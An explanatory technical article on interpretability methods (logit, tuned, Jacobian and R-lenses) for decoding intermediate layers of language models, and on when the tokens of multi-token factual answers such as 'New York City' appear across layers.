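# Decoding the intermediate layers of language models to follow how multi-token facts are recalled

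## How a language model produces a name, token by token and layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. It does this in a stack of layers, typically several dozen, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Since 2020, researchers have turned the numbers from a middle layer into a ranking of possible next words. The simplest method, the logit lens, reuses the model's own output step. Repeating this at every layer shows how the eventual answer rises in the ranking.

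Much of this work concerns factual recall, where the model completes a sentence with a fact it picked up in training. The answers are often names, and a model writes most names in several steps. To judge what part of a name a middle layer holds, a reader needs to know exactly which numbers the researcher decoded and at which step. This section uses an example from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), which studied the order in which the parts of such an answer appear. Given the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model continues with "New York City".

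### Tokens, positions and layers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "New York City" is three tokens. Rarer names break into fragments, such as Mand-el-bro-t, and "Washington D.C." is five tokens because each full stop is a separate token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports token counts for the names in a standard test set, using the tokenizer of the Pythia family of open research models. Of these names, 87% took two or more tokens, and the median was three, the same as for "New York City".

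Each token occupies one position in the text. If every word of the prompt is one token, "Liberty" is at position 4 and "in" at position 7. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has hundreds of components in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Information about word order enters either at this step or inside the attention blocks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current models add it inside the attention blocks.

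Every layer then applies two blocks at every position. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head gives every position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, one head contributes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to position $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what to take from it and $W_O$ determines how to add it at the destination. The restriction $j \le i$, known as causal masking, keeps a position from receiving anything from later tokens. The other block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position without reference to any other position. Researchers often describe MLP blocks as a memory: one matrix detects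 patterns in the vector and a second adds content associated with them.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output. This vector is the residual state. Written out over all layers, it is a running sum: the embedding plus everything that the blocks have added so far at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this sum as a communication channel, because layers influence one another only through what they add to it and take from it.

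The sum has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so one can feed a middle state to the output step. Content that an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units do this. A token that is easy to decode at one layer can therefore become hard to decode at a later one. The residual state at "in" contains a provisional prediction of the next token, but some of it may be information for later positions, which can attend to this one.

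### From the last state to a probability

After the last layer the model normalizes the state at the final position, which rescales it to a standard size. In many current models this means dividing every component by the root mean square of all components and multiplying by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

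$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_N^{L}), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Here $N$ is the final position, $L$ is the number of layers, and $v$ and $u$ are vocabulary tokens. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two candidates, a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.88, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 12 and 10.

Many accounts, including those of Geva and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, leave normalization out of their equations to keep the sum simple. Normalization complicates the sum slightly because its divisor depends on the whole state, so the effect of one layer's contribution on a score depends on what all the other layers have added.

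The unembedding matrix is also not the reverse of the embedding table. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with no layers, embedding followed by unembedding can at best reproduce which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Decoding the state at "in" before the first layer would therefore tend to favor words that commonly follow "in" over "in" itself.

### Three passes for three tokens

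The final state at "in" yields a distribution over single tokens, which has no entry for "New York City". To write the name, the model generates "New", appends it to the text and computes again. The second pass takes its output from the position of "New" and should yield "York", and the third takes its output from the position of "York" and should yield "City". Each token is produced from the state one position before it, so a researcher who follows "York" through the layers is decoding the states at "New".

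Causal masking leaves the states at earlier positions unchanged when the text grows. Each pass therefore adds one new column of states, and each attention block in that column can read the states at the same depth in earlier columns. When the model computes "City", it can use the states it computed while producing "New" and "York".

The probability of the whole name is a product. Writing $x$ for the prompt,

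$$P(\text{New York City} \mid x) = P(\text{New} \mid x)\; P(\text{York} \mid x, \text{New})\; P(\text{City} \mid x, \text{New York}).$$

If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented values), each given the tokens before it, the name has a probability of 0.36, but no single pass computes that number. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) stresses that a next-token predictor defines only the probability of one future token, and that the probability of a sequence comes from multiplying the probabilities at each step.

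The product has two drawbacks as a measure of what a model has learned about a place. First, adding tokens to a name can never raise it, so "New York City" cannot get more than the 0.45 that "New York" gets in the example as the start of a continuation. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate answers of different lengths by their average log probability per token instead, which is −0.34 for the invented values. Second, the product covers only one string of tokens, while "NYC" names the same city and has its own probability. Morand and colleagues had the same problem when scoring decoded names, since their exact-match test counts "New York City" as a failure where the text had "NYC".

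### Teacher forcing

In the passes described above, the model conditions on tokens it has written itself. Under teacher forcing, it conditions on the correct earlier tokens instead. The term comes from training, where the model predicts each token of a reference text given the true tokens before it. In recall experiments, it means putting "New" into the text and testing whether the model predicts "York" next, even if the model would have written something else after "in".

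Teacher forcing also takes little compute. Causal masking prevents any position from using later tokens, so a single pass over the full text gives the states for all answer positions at once, as *From Recursion to Convolution* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) explains. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes a common way to record states using this property. The model first writes its answer, always taking the most probable token, and a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and answer then collects the states. Because the supplied tokens are the model's own, the states match those of ordinary writing, apart from rounding.

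When the earlier tokens come from an answer key instead, the model may be continuing a name that it would never have started. Given "New York", it can add "City" because the phrase is familiar, without using anything about the statue. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate an extreme case in training. Their task is to find a route through a graph in which several paths leave one central node. Given the true first step, a model can get nearly every later step by looking up the one edge that leads onward, but to get the first step itself, it must find out which path reaches the goal.

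This probably matters for the central study as well. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues list 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third. I would expect equal counts if they had kept only answers that the model wrote correctly from start to finish. They most likely tested each position separately, with the correct earlier tokens in place.

### Rank and KL divergence

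A token's rank is its position when all tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by score, with the highest score at rank 1. The softmax preserves this order, so sorting by probability gives the same ranks. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token at rank 10 scores higher than nearly all the others. Rank doesn't show how large the gaps between tokens are, so a token at rank 1 can have a probability of 0.95 or of 0.05.

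Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole distributions. For a reference distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "New" and "Paris", and that the model's final output gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A middle layer, once decoded, gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, which is about 0.23. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.) Swapping the roles of the two distributions gives 0.31, so the direction needs stating. Other values for the middle layer give the following, always against a final output of 0.9 and 0.1:

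| Middle layer: "New", "Paris" | Rank of "New" | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.52, 0.48 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.48, 0.52 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 2 | 1.76 |

From the first row to the third, the distribution changes considerably while the rank stays the same. The top token then changes between the third and fourth rows, although the distribution barely does. A plot of ranks can therefore jump suddenly where a plot of divergences changes gradually.

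### What is known of factual recall

Much of the standard picture comes from experiments that damage or block part of the computation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer, and then restored single states to see which brought the answer back. The state that did so was typically at the subject's last token, here "Liberty". Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the answering position to the subject in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking it in middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In their account, early MLP blocks add many attributes of the statue to the state at "Liberty", information about the relation ("is located in") reaches the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then carry the matching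 attribute from "Liberty" to "in". They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

This account has exceptions. For the subject "Madame de Montesson", Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was "Madame". Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarize later work in which contributions from several mechanisms at different positions add up to the answer. For facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found in four open models that the year in the prompt affects the answer partly through the subject's last token and partly through direct attention from the answering position. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates factual associations more in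 the attention blocks than in the MLP blocks of Qwen-based models. Still, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two main sites even in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

The account has a large gap for multi-token names. Geva and colleagues define the attribute as the single token the model predicts next, even when it is only a fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Niwa and colleagues also measure their interventions on the first token of each answer. These experiments give evidence about how "New" reaches the position of "in", but they don't show whether "York" and "City" reach it too.

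### Names already read and names still to come

Morand and colleagues decode names that are already in the text. They take the residual state at the last token of a mention, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and try to regenerate the mention from it. In the running example, that would mean recovering "Statue of Liberty" from the state at "Liberty". Gupta and colleagues instead start from the state at "in" and follow an answer that the model has yet to write.

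At "Liberty", the input contains every token of the name, and attention can bring the earlier ones to that position. At "in", the input contains no token of "New York City", so any trace of that name must come from the model's parameters and the prompt. Positions partway through the name combine the two cases. At "York", for example, the input contains the first two tokens of the name but not the third.

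Successfully decoding a name that is already in the text is therefore weak evidence that a name still to come can be decoded. Even for names in the text, Morand and colleagues found that the last token's state often does not contain the full mention. The model has little need to store it there, since later steps can attend to the earlier tokens. At "in", there are no earlier tokens of "New York City" to attend to, but the model does not need the whole name yet, because the first pass only has to produce "New".

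## Three ways to turn an intermediate state into token predictions

Training fitted the model's output step to the states that leave the last layer, not to those halfway up the stack. The common decoding methods keep that output step and differ in what they do to the state beforehand. Let $h$ stand for the residual state at the chosen position after layer $\ell$. Each method, or lens, computes the scores

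$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(M_\ell\,h + c_\ell),$$

where $M_\ell$ is a square matrix and $c_\ell$ a vector, both the same for every prompt.

| Lens | Matrix $M_\ell$ | Vector $c_\ell$ | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | zero | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | training to match the final output |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | $J_\ell$ | zero | the model's derivatives, averaged over text |
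| R-lens | $J_\ell$ with modified derivatives | zero | the same average, with changed rules |

Unlike attention, a fixed matrix and vector cannot bring in information from other positions. They can still affect the token ranking. The matrix can change which tokens a direction in the state favors, and the vector can favor some tokens regardless of the state.

### The logit lens

The simplest choice is to leave the state alone, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Since the residual state is a running sum, the last state equals the middle state plus everything that later blocks add:

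$$x_i^{L} = h + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. The lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

The readouts in GPT-2 were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout was "oreceptor" at a middle layer and "oregressive" at later layers. The lens shows the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

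The method needs no fitting, and decoding a state takes one multiplication by the unembedding matrix. Implementations normalize the state differently. The plots by nostalgebraist use normalized states without the learned rescaling, whereas *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) defines the lens with the model's full final normalization. The rescaling stretches some components more than others, so including it can change which token ranks first.

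The logit lens assumes that all layers share one set of coordinates, so a direction that means "New" in the last state must also mean "New" in a middle one. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its states at every layer and compute the same function as GPT-2, and the lens would return nonsense. Two features of ordinary models make such rotations less likely. Blocks add to the state instead of replacing it, so content keeps its direction by default. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones.

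These are general reasons to expect shared coordinates, but a given model may not have them. For example, the lens failed on the GPT-Neo models. Belrose and colleagues recount that nostalgebraist then tried running the last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it, which helped only partly.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to two causes. One is the zero in place of the missing updates. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the output step relies on that vector, and a state without it looks unlike anything the output step normally receives. Their remedy is to add a learned vector $b_\ell$. The other cause is drift in the coordinates. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among the components of the state became less similar the more layers lay between two states, and layer 4 introduced two components with far higher variance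 than the rest. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for this, which gives

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

To fit the lens, one runs the model on ordinary text and records the state after each layer along with the final distribution over tokens. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average KL divergence between the two predictions, with the final output as the reference:

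$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h)\big)\big].$$

The model, including its unembedding matrix, stays frozen during training. Each layer's learned matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of lenses for a model took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. With 4,096-component states and a 50,000-token vocabulary, each layer's lens has about 17 million learned numbers, compared with about 205 million in a separate unembedding matrix for that layer.

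The tuned lens gives the best guess at the model's final prediction that this kind of map can extract from the state. It is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward it for recovering facts that the model gets wrong. However, it can use any pattern that helps predict the output, even one that the model ignores. Suppose that the upper layers copy "New" from the state at "Liberty" to the state at "in", and that the middle state at "in" already has a faint trace of the same answer, which no later block uses. The trained matrix may amplify this trace and rank "New" first. The lens would then predict the output correctly but misrepresent how the model arrived at it.

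The lens can handle different coordinates at different layers, as long as one linear map per layer can translate them for all prompts. Some evidence suggests that the coordinates change gradually. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss, and the loss tended to be smaller where the states' patterns of variation were more similar (rank correlation −0.78).

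### A rotation and a bias in two dimensions

A model with two-component states and three tokens shows what a matrix and a vector can each do. Leave out normalization, and let the rows of the unembedding matrix be

$$\text{New} = (1,0), \qquad \text{the} = (0,1), \qquad \text{Paris} = (-1,0).$$

A token's score is the dot product of its row and the state. For the state (0, 1), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and the other two tokens a score of 0.

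Now let the matrix rotate the state clockwise by 90 degrees:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same state now decodes to "New". If the model's remaining layers perform this rotation, the model will output "New", and the logit lens gave the wrong token for a state that was leading to the right answer. If they leave the state unchanged, "New" is an artifact of the rotation. We can't determine which is the case from the readout alone.

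For the effect of a bias, drop the rotation and add the vector (0, 3) to every state:

| State | Added vector | Score of "New" | Score of "the" | Score of "Paris" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 | −1 | New |
| (−1, 0) | none | −1 | 0 | 1 | Paris |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | −1 | the |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | −1 | 3 | 1 | the |

The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are opposites and decode to different cities without the bias, but with the bias both decode to "the" with a probability of 0.87. Their predictions then differ only below the top token, where "New" ranks second for one state and "Paris" for the other. A researcher who records only the top token would conclude that the state contains no information about the city.

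Training can produce such a vector because, when an early state gives little information about the output, predicting common tokens gives the lowest average divergence. "The" is one of the most common words in English.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also inserts a matrix, but the matrix comes from the model's own derivatives instead of from training. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In the Jacobian of a final state with respect to a middle state, each entry is the rate at which one component of the final state changes as one component of the middle state changes, with everything else held fixed. In the notation used so far, the definition that Petrowitsch and colleagues give is

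$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}}\Big], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Position $i$ is where the change occurs, and $j$ runs over that position and all later ones in the prompt.

Fitting starts with a forward pass over a prompt. A backward pass, the procedure used to compute derivatives in training, then takes one component of the final state, summed over all positions, and computes its derivative with respect to the state at every earlier layer and position. Causal masking prevents position $i$ from affecting earlier positions, so only the terms with $j \ge i$ remain. Each backward pass fills one row of the matrix, so the procedure repeats for every component. The last step is to average the matrices over positions and prompts.

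*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reproduces the standard recipe, which uses 1,000 prompts of up to 128 tokens. The recipe leaves out the last position, and also the first 16 because the earliest positions receive unusual amounts of attention and have atypical states. The published formula averages over later positions, while the code sums over them. If all prompts are equally long and every pair of positions counts equally, the two differ only by a constant factor, which normalization removes.

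With 4,096 components per state, 1,000 prompts require about 4.1 million backward passes, although these can run in batches. Far fewer prompts may be enough. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) notes that 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in the original tests. Neel Nanda's team used 25 prompts for a model with 27 billion parameters. For a model with 397 billion, fitting on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. Once the matrix has been fitted, decoding a state takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens, the same as with the tuned lens.

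Roughly, the J-lens shows which tokens a push in the direction of the current state would make more likely, now or later in the text, on average over ordinary contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. In the two-dimensional example, if the remaining layers always rotate the state clockwise, every Jacobian is that rotation, and so is their average. The J-lens would then correctly decode (0, 1) as "New", as would a well-trained tuned lens.

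The two can differ when several positions contribute to the answer. Changing the unused trace at "in" would not affect the output, so the derivative in that direction would be zero at that prompt, but the tuned lens could still use the trace in its prediction. Nanda similarly says that a regression captures whatever the model tends to compute later in such contexts, while a derivative measures only the effect of the present content.

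The derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but the lens multiplies the matrix by the entire state. The matrix is also averaged over other prompts. A Jacobian computed at "in" for the Statue of Liberty would describe how the model responds there, but the average over encyclopedia passages may not. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it, and they plot the mismatch for four open models.

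The output step also involves a smaller approximation. *REVEAL* (2026) observes that averaging the Jacobians of residual states differs from averaging the derivatives of the scores, because normalization depends on the context.

Whether the matrix is really so different from a trained one is a matter of dispute. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from the middle state to the expected final states:

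$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

On this view, the J-lens would be a regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a term for the error this causes, and in Qwen3-8B they find that it grows with distance from the output, which would make the lens least reliable in early layers. The identity also assumes that the final states depend only on $h$. In an actual prompt they also depend on the states at other positions, which a derivative holds fixed but a regression on real text lets vary. For factual recall, where much of the information about the answer comes from the subject's position, this difference probably matters more than whether the states are Gaussian.

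The J-lens has no added vector, so it cannot insert a fixed guess the way the bias (0, 3) does. However, if the states at a layer have a large average component, $J_\ell$ maps that component to the same scores for every prompt, and some tokens may rank high on many unrelated prompts.

### Effects on later positions

The sum over $j \ge i$ matters because models often compute information before they use it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", as Nanda explains, even though "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. The logit lens scores "basketball" at that position as a candidate for the next token. The J-lens also counts any increase in the score of "basketball" several tokens later, after attention has carried the information to "of".

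Multi-token names raise the same issue within the answer, since the model produces "York" and "City" at later positions. If the state at "in" already contains information that later attention blocks use to produce "York", a logit lens may still rank "York" low because it is a poor continuation of "located in". The tuned lens has the same limitation, since it is trained at "in" to match the distribution for the next token. The J-lens could detect this information.

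A high score for "York" at "in" would still be ambiguous, because the matrix adds together the effects on all later positions. The ranking does not show whether the state promotes "York" as the next token, the one after, or a word in the following sentence. "New", "York" and "City" could all rank high without any sign of their order. Like the model's own output, the ranking also has no entry for "New York City" as a unit, so scoring whole names requires a different kind of lens.

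Fitting also leaves out one way an early state affects a name. A change at "in" might lead the model to write "New" instead of "Paris", and "New" would then make "York" likely. The derivative does not include this effect, because the prompts are fixed texts, as in teacher forcing, and the next token stays the same. It includes only the effects that attention carries directly from one position's states to another's.

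The average also favors some kinds of content over others. For a direction $v$ in the middle state, Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. For example, with invented values, a direction with an effect of 2 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.4, while one with an effect of 1 and consistencies of both 0.9 gets 0.81. Their version averages only over later positions, not the present one. The topic of a document has a steady effect from word to word, whereas information about the type of the next word changes quickly. By this reasoning, the lens should respond more readily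 to a general association with New York than to a signal for "York" at a single position.

It is less clear how much the later positions add in practice. In a 128-token prompt, the standard recipe uses 111 positions. These form 6,216 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, and fewer than 2% of the pairs join a position to itself. But in Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total squared effect, and that many of the strong pairs join a position to itself or to a near neighbor.

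They also refitted the lens with parts of the sum removed and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 such combinations over six tasks, compared with 17.1 for a version with only same-position effects and 15.0 for a version without them. Nanda interprets the original paper's tests as showing a larger role for later positions, because versions limited to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens in those tests. The two sets of tests used different models and scores, and neither covered the later tokens of a name.

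### The R-lens

In early layers, J-lens readouts often consist of unrelated fragments. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda suspected that errors build up as the backward pass travels through many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) keeps the J-lens procedure but replaces three rules in the backward pass with rules from Relevance Patching. Rezaei Jafari (2025) developed that method in *RelP* to predict the results of activation patching without running every patch. On one task, its predictions for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the true results, compared with 0.006 for ordinary derivatives.

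One rule concerns normalization, which divides the state by its own size. If every component of a state grows by 10%, its size also grows by 10% and the normalized result stays the same. The ordinary derivative with respect to the state's scale is therefore zero, even though a block's output depends entirely on its input. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which makes this derivative nonzero.

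The other two rules apply inside the MLP blocks. Many current models use $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so the slope at $z = -2$ becomes 0.12 instead of −0.09. The block then multiplies the result by a second value. If the two values are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its derivative and adding the results gives 12. The R-lens halves both derivatives so that the sum is also 6. Attention and the linear parts of the model keep their ordinary derivatives.

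The resulting matrix, which is no longer an average Jacobian, is closer to a measure of how much the current state contributes to later outputs than to a prediction of what a small change would do. The method handles coordinates as the J-lens does, with one linear map per layer, and adds negligible computation. Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines similar backward rules with a selection step. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the procedure sorts states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts. This reintroduces some training on chosen examples, which the plain J-lens avoids.

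The changed rules affect only the backward pass. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, provides matched pairs of J-lens and R-lens that decode the same states. Both lenses in a pair are fitted on 25 prompts, with the second-to-last layer as the target. Their readouts can still differ widely. In one example from Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, "basketball" first appears at the token "Jordan" in layer 4 with the R-lens and in layer 20 with the J-lens. The model's computation is identical, so the 16-layer gap comes entirely from the decoder.

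## When a token appears, and what was found for multi-token facts

A lens ranks tokens at every layer, so following one answer token through a 32-layer model produces 32 ranks. Studies that cover thousands of tokens reduce each token's ranks to one number, the layer at which the token appears. Two definitions of that layer are common, and they can give layers that are far apart for the same token.

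### First-crossing and settling layers

Let $r_\ell$ be the token's rank after layer $\ell$, and choose a threshold $k$, such as rank 1 or rank 10. The first-crossing layer is the earliest layer at which the token ranks $k$ or better. The settling layer is the earliest layer from which it ranks $k$ or better all the way to the end:

$$F_k = \min\{\ell : r_\ell \le k\}, \qquad S_k = \min\{\ell : r_m \le k \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}.$$

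Suppose that a lens gives "New" the ranks 900, 40, 1, 6, 3, 1, 1, 1 in an eight-layer model (invented values). "New" first reaches rank 1 at layer 3, drops back for two layers, and holds rank 1 from layer 6 onward. Its first-crossing layer for rank 1 is therefore 3 and its settling layer is 6. Other thresholds give other answers:

| Threshold | First-crossing layer | Settling layer |
|---|---|---|
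| Rank 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Rank 5 or better | 3 | 5 |
| Rank 10 or better | 3 | 3 |
| Rank 50 or better | 2 | 2 |

A token can't settle before it first crosses, and a looser threshold can only move either layer earlier or leave it in place.

The names vary between papers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, call the settling layer for rank 1 the "prediction depth". Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, define a "settling depth" that is really a first crossing. They measure how far each layer's distribution is from the final one, using Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence). Their settling depth is the first layer where the lowest divergence so far is at or below a threshold. That is always the first layer where the divergence itself is at or below the threshold, even if it rises above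 it again later. With divergences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the settling depth is layer 2, although the divergence stays below 0.5 only from layer 4.

### What each choice rewards

First crossing counts a token as having appeared once it ranks first at a single layer, which favors tokens that a lens ranks first by default. If a lens ranked "the" first at layer 1 for every prompt, every prompt that the model continues with "the" would have a first-crossing layer of 1, even if the state at that layer contained nothing specific to the prompt.

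Settling has the opposite weakness, because one small change near the end can delay it even after a long stable stretch. A token with ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 settles only at layer 8, perhaps because of a near-tie at layer 7.

Late changes of this kind do occur. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to puzzles that end in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the answer is a family relation. In every model tested, the combined probability of relation words was very high at some layer about two-thirds of the way up. In almost all of the models, it then dipped in the final layers. Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case. On many of the longest puzzles, the right word reached rank 1 but did not stay there. The middle layers ranked it first up to 50% of the time, but the final layer did so only 10% of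 the time, often ranking a row of underscores higher.

The threshold also affects the layer at which a token first counts as present. Rank 1 requires the token to outrank every other token, whereas a threshold of 10 may only require it to be one of several plausible cities. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from two-step questions, where a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. At the token "Dallas", the J-lens placed "Texas" among the top five words from layer 6 onward, but "Dallas" remained the top word for much longer, and "Texas" was still second at layer 21. Across the US questions, the median first-crossing layer for the top five was 7 with the J-lens and 22 with the logit lens. A first-crossing layer therefore means little unless the lens and threshold are stated with it.

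The average layer at which a group's tokens appear can also be misleading. If half of them appear at layer 5 and half at layer 25, the average is layer 15, where none of them appear.

### The fact-recall study

Gupta and colleagues used first-crossing layers to study names of several tokens. They took their facts from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts built for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and sorted them by whether the answer took one, two or three tokens. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. For each answer token, they decoded the states at the position that produces it, using the tuned lenses released by Belrose and colleagues. For each of a range of rank thresholds, they recorded the earliest layer at which the token crossed the threshold, and averaged these layers over the prompts.

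In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, single-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 on average, and the first tokens of multi-token answers around layer 25. For three-token answers, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. In Llama3-8B, also with 32 layers, single-token answers appeared around layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. The curves for GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B also show first tokens appearing in much later layers than the tokens that follow them.

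These layer numbers come from separate forward passes. The model has already written "New York" by the time "City" appears at layer 12, so the numbers aren't evidence that it finds the end of the name first.

The results cover only correct answers. Gupta and colleagues chose this restriction because a correct answer has a known length, while a wrong one may run into unrelated text or not be a fact at all. They analyzed wrong answers separately, and part of the pattern changed. The restriction also removes every case where the right name ranks first at some layer and then loses that rank, as the relation words did in Phi-4-Reasoning. The averages therefore describe successful recall, and a model in which the right name often ranked first and then fell could produce the same curves.

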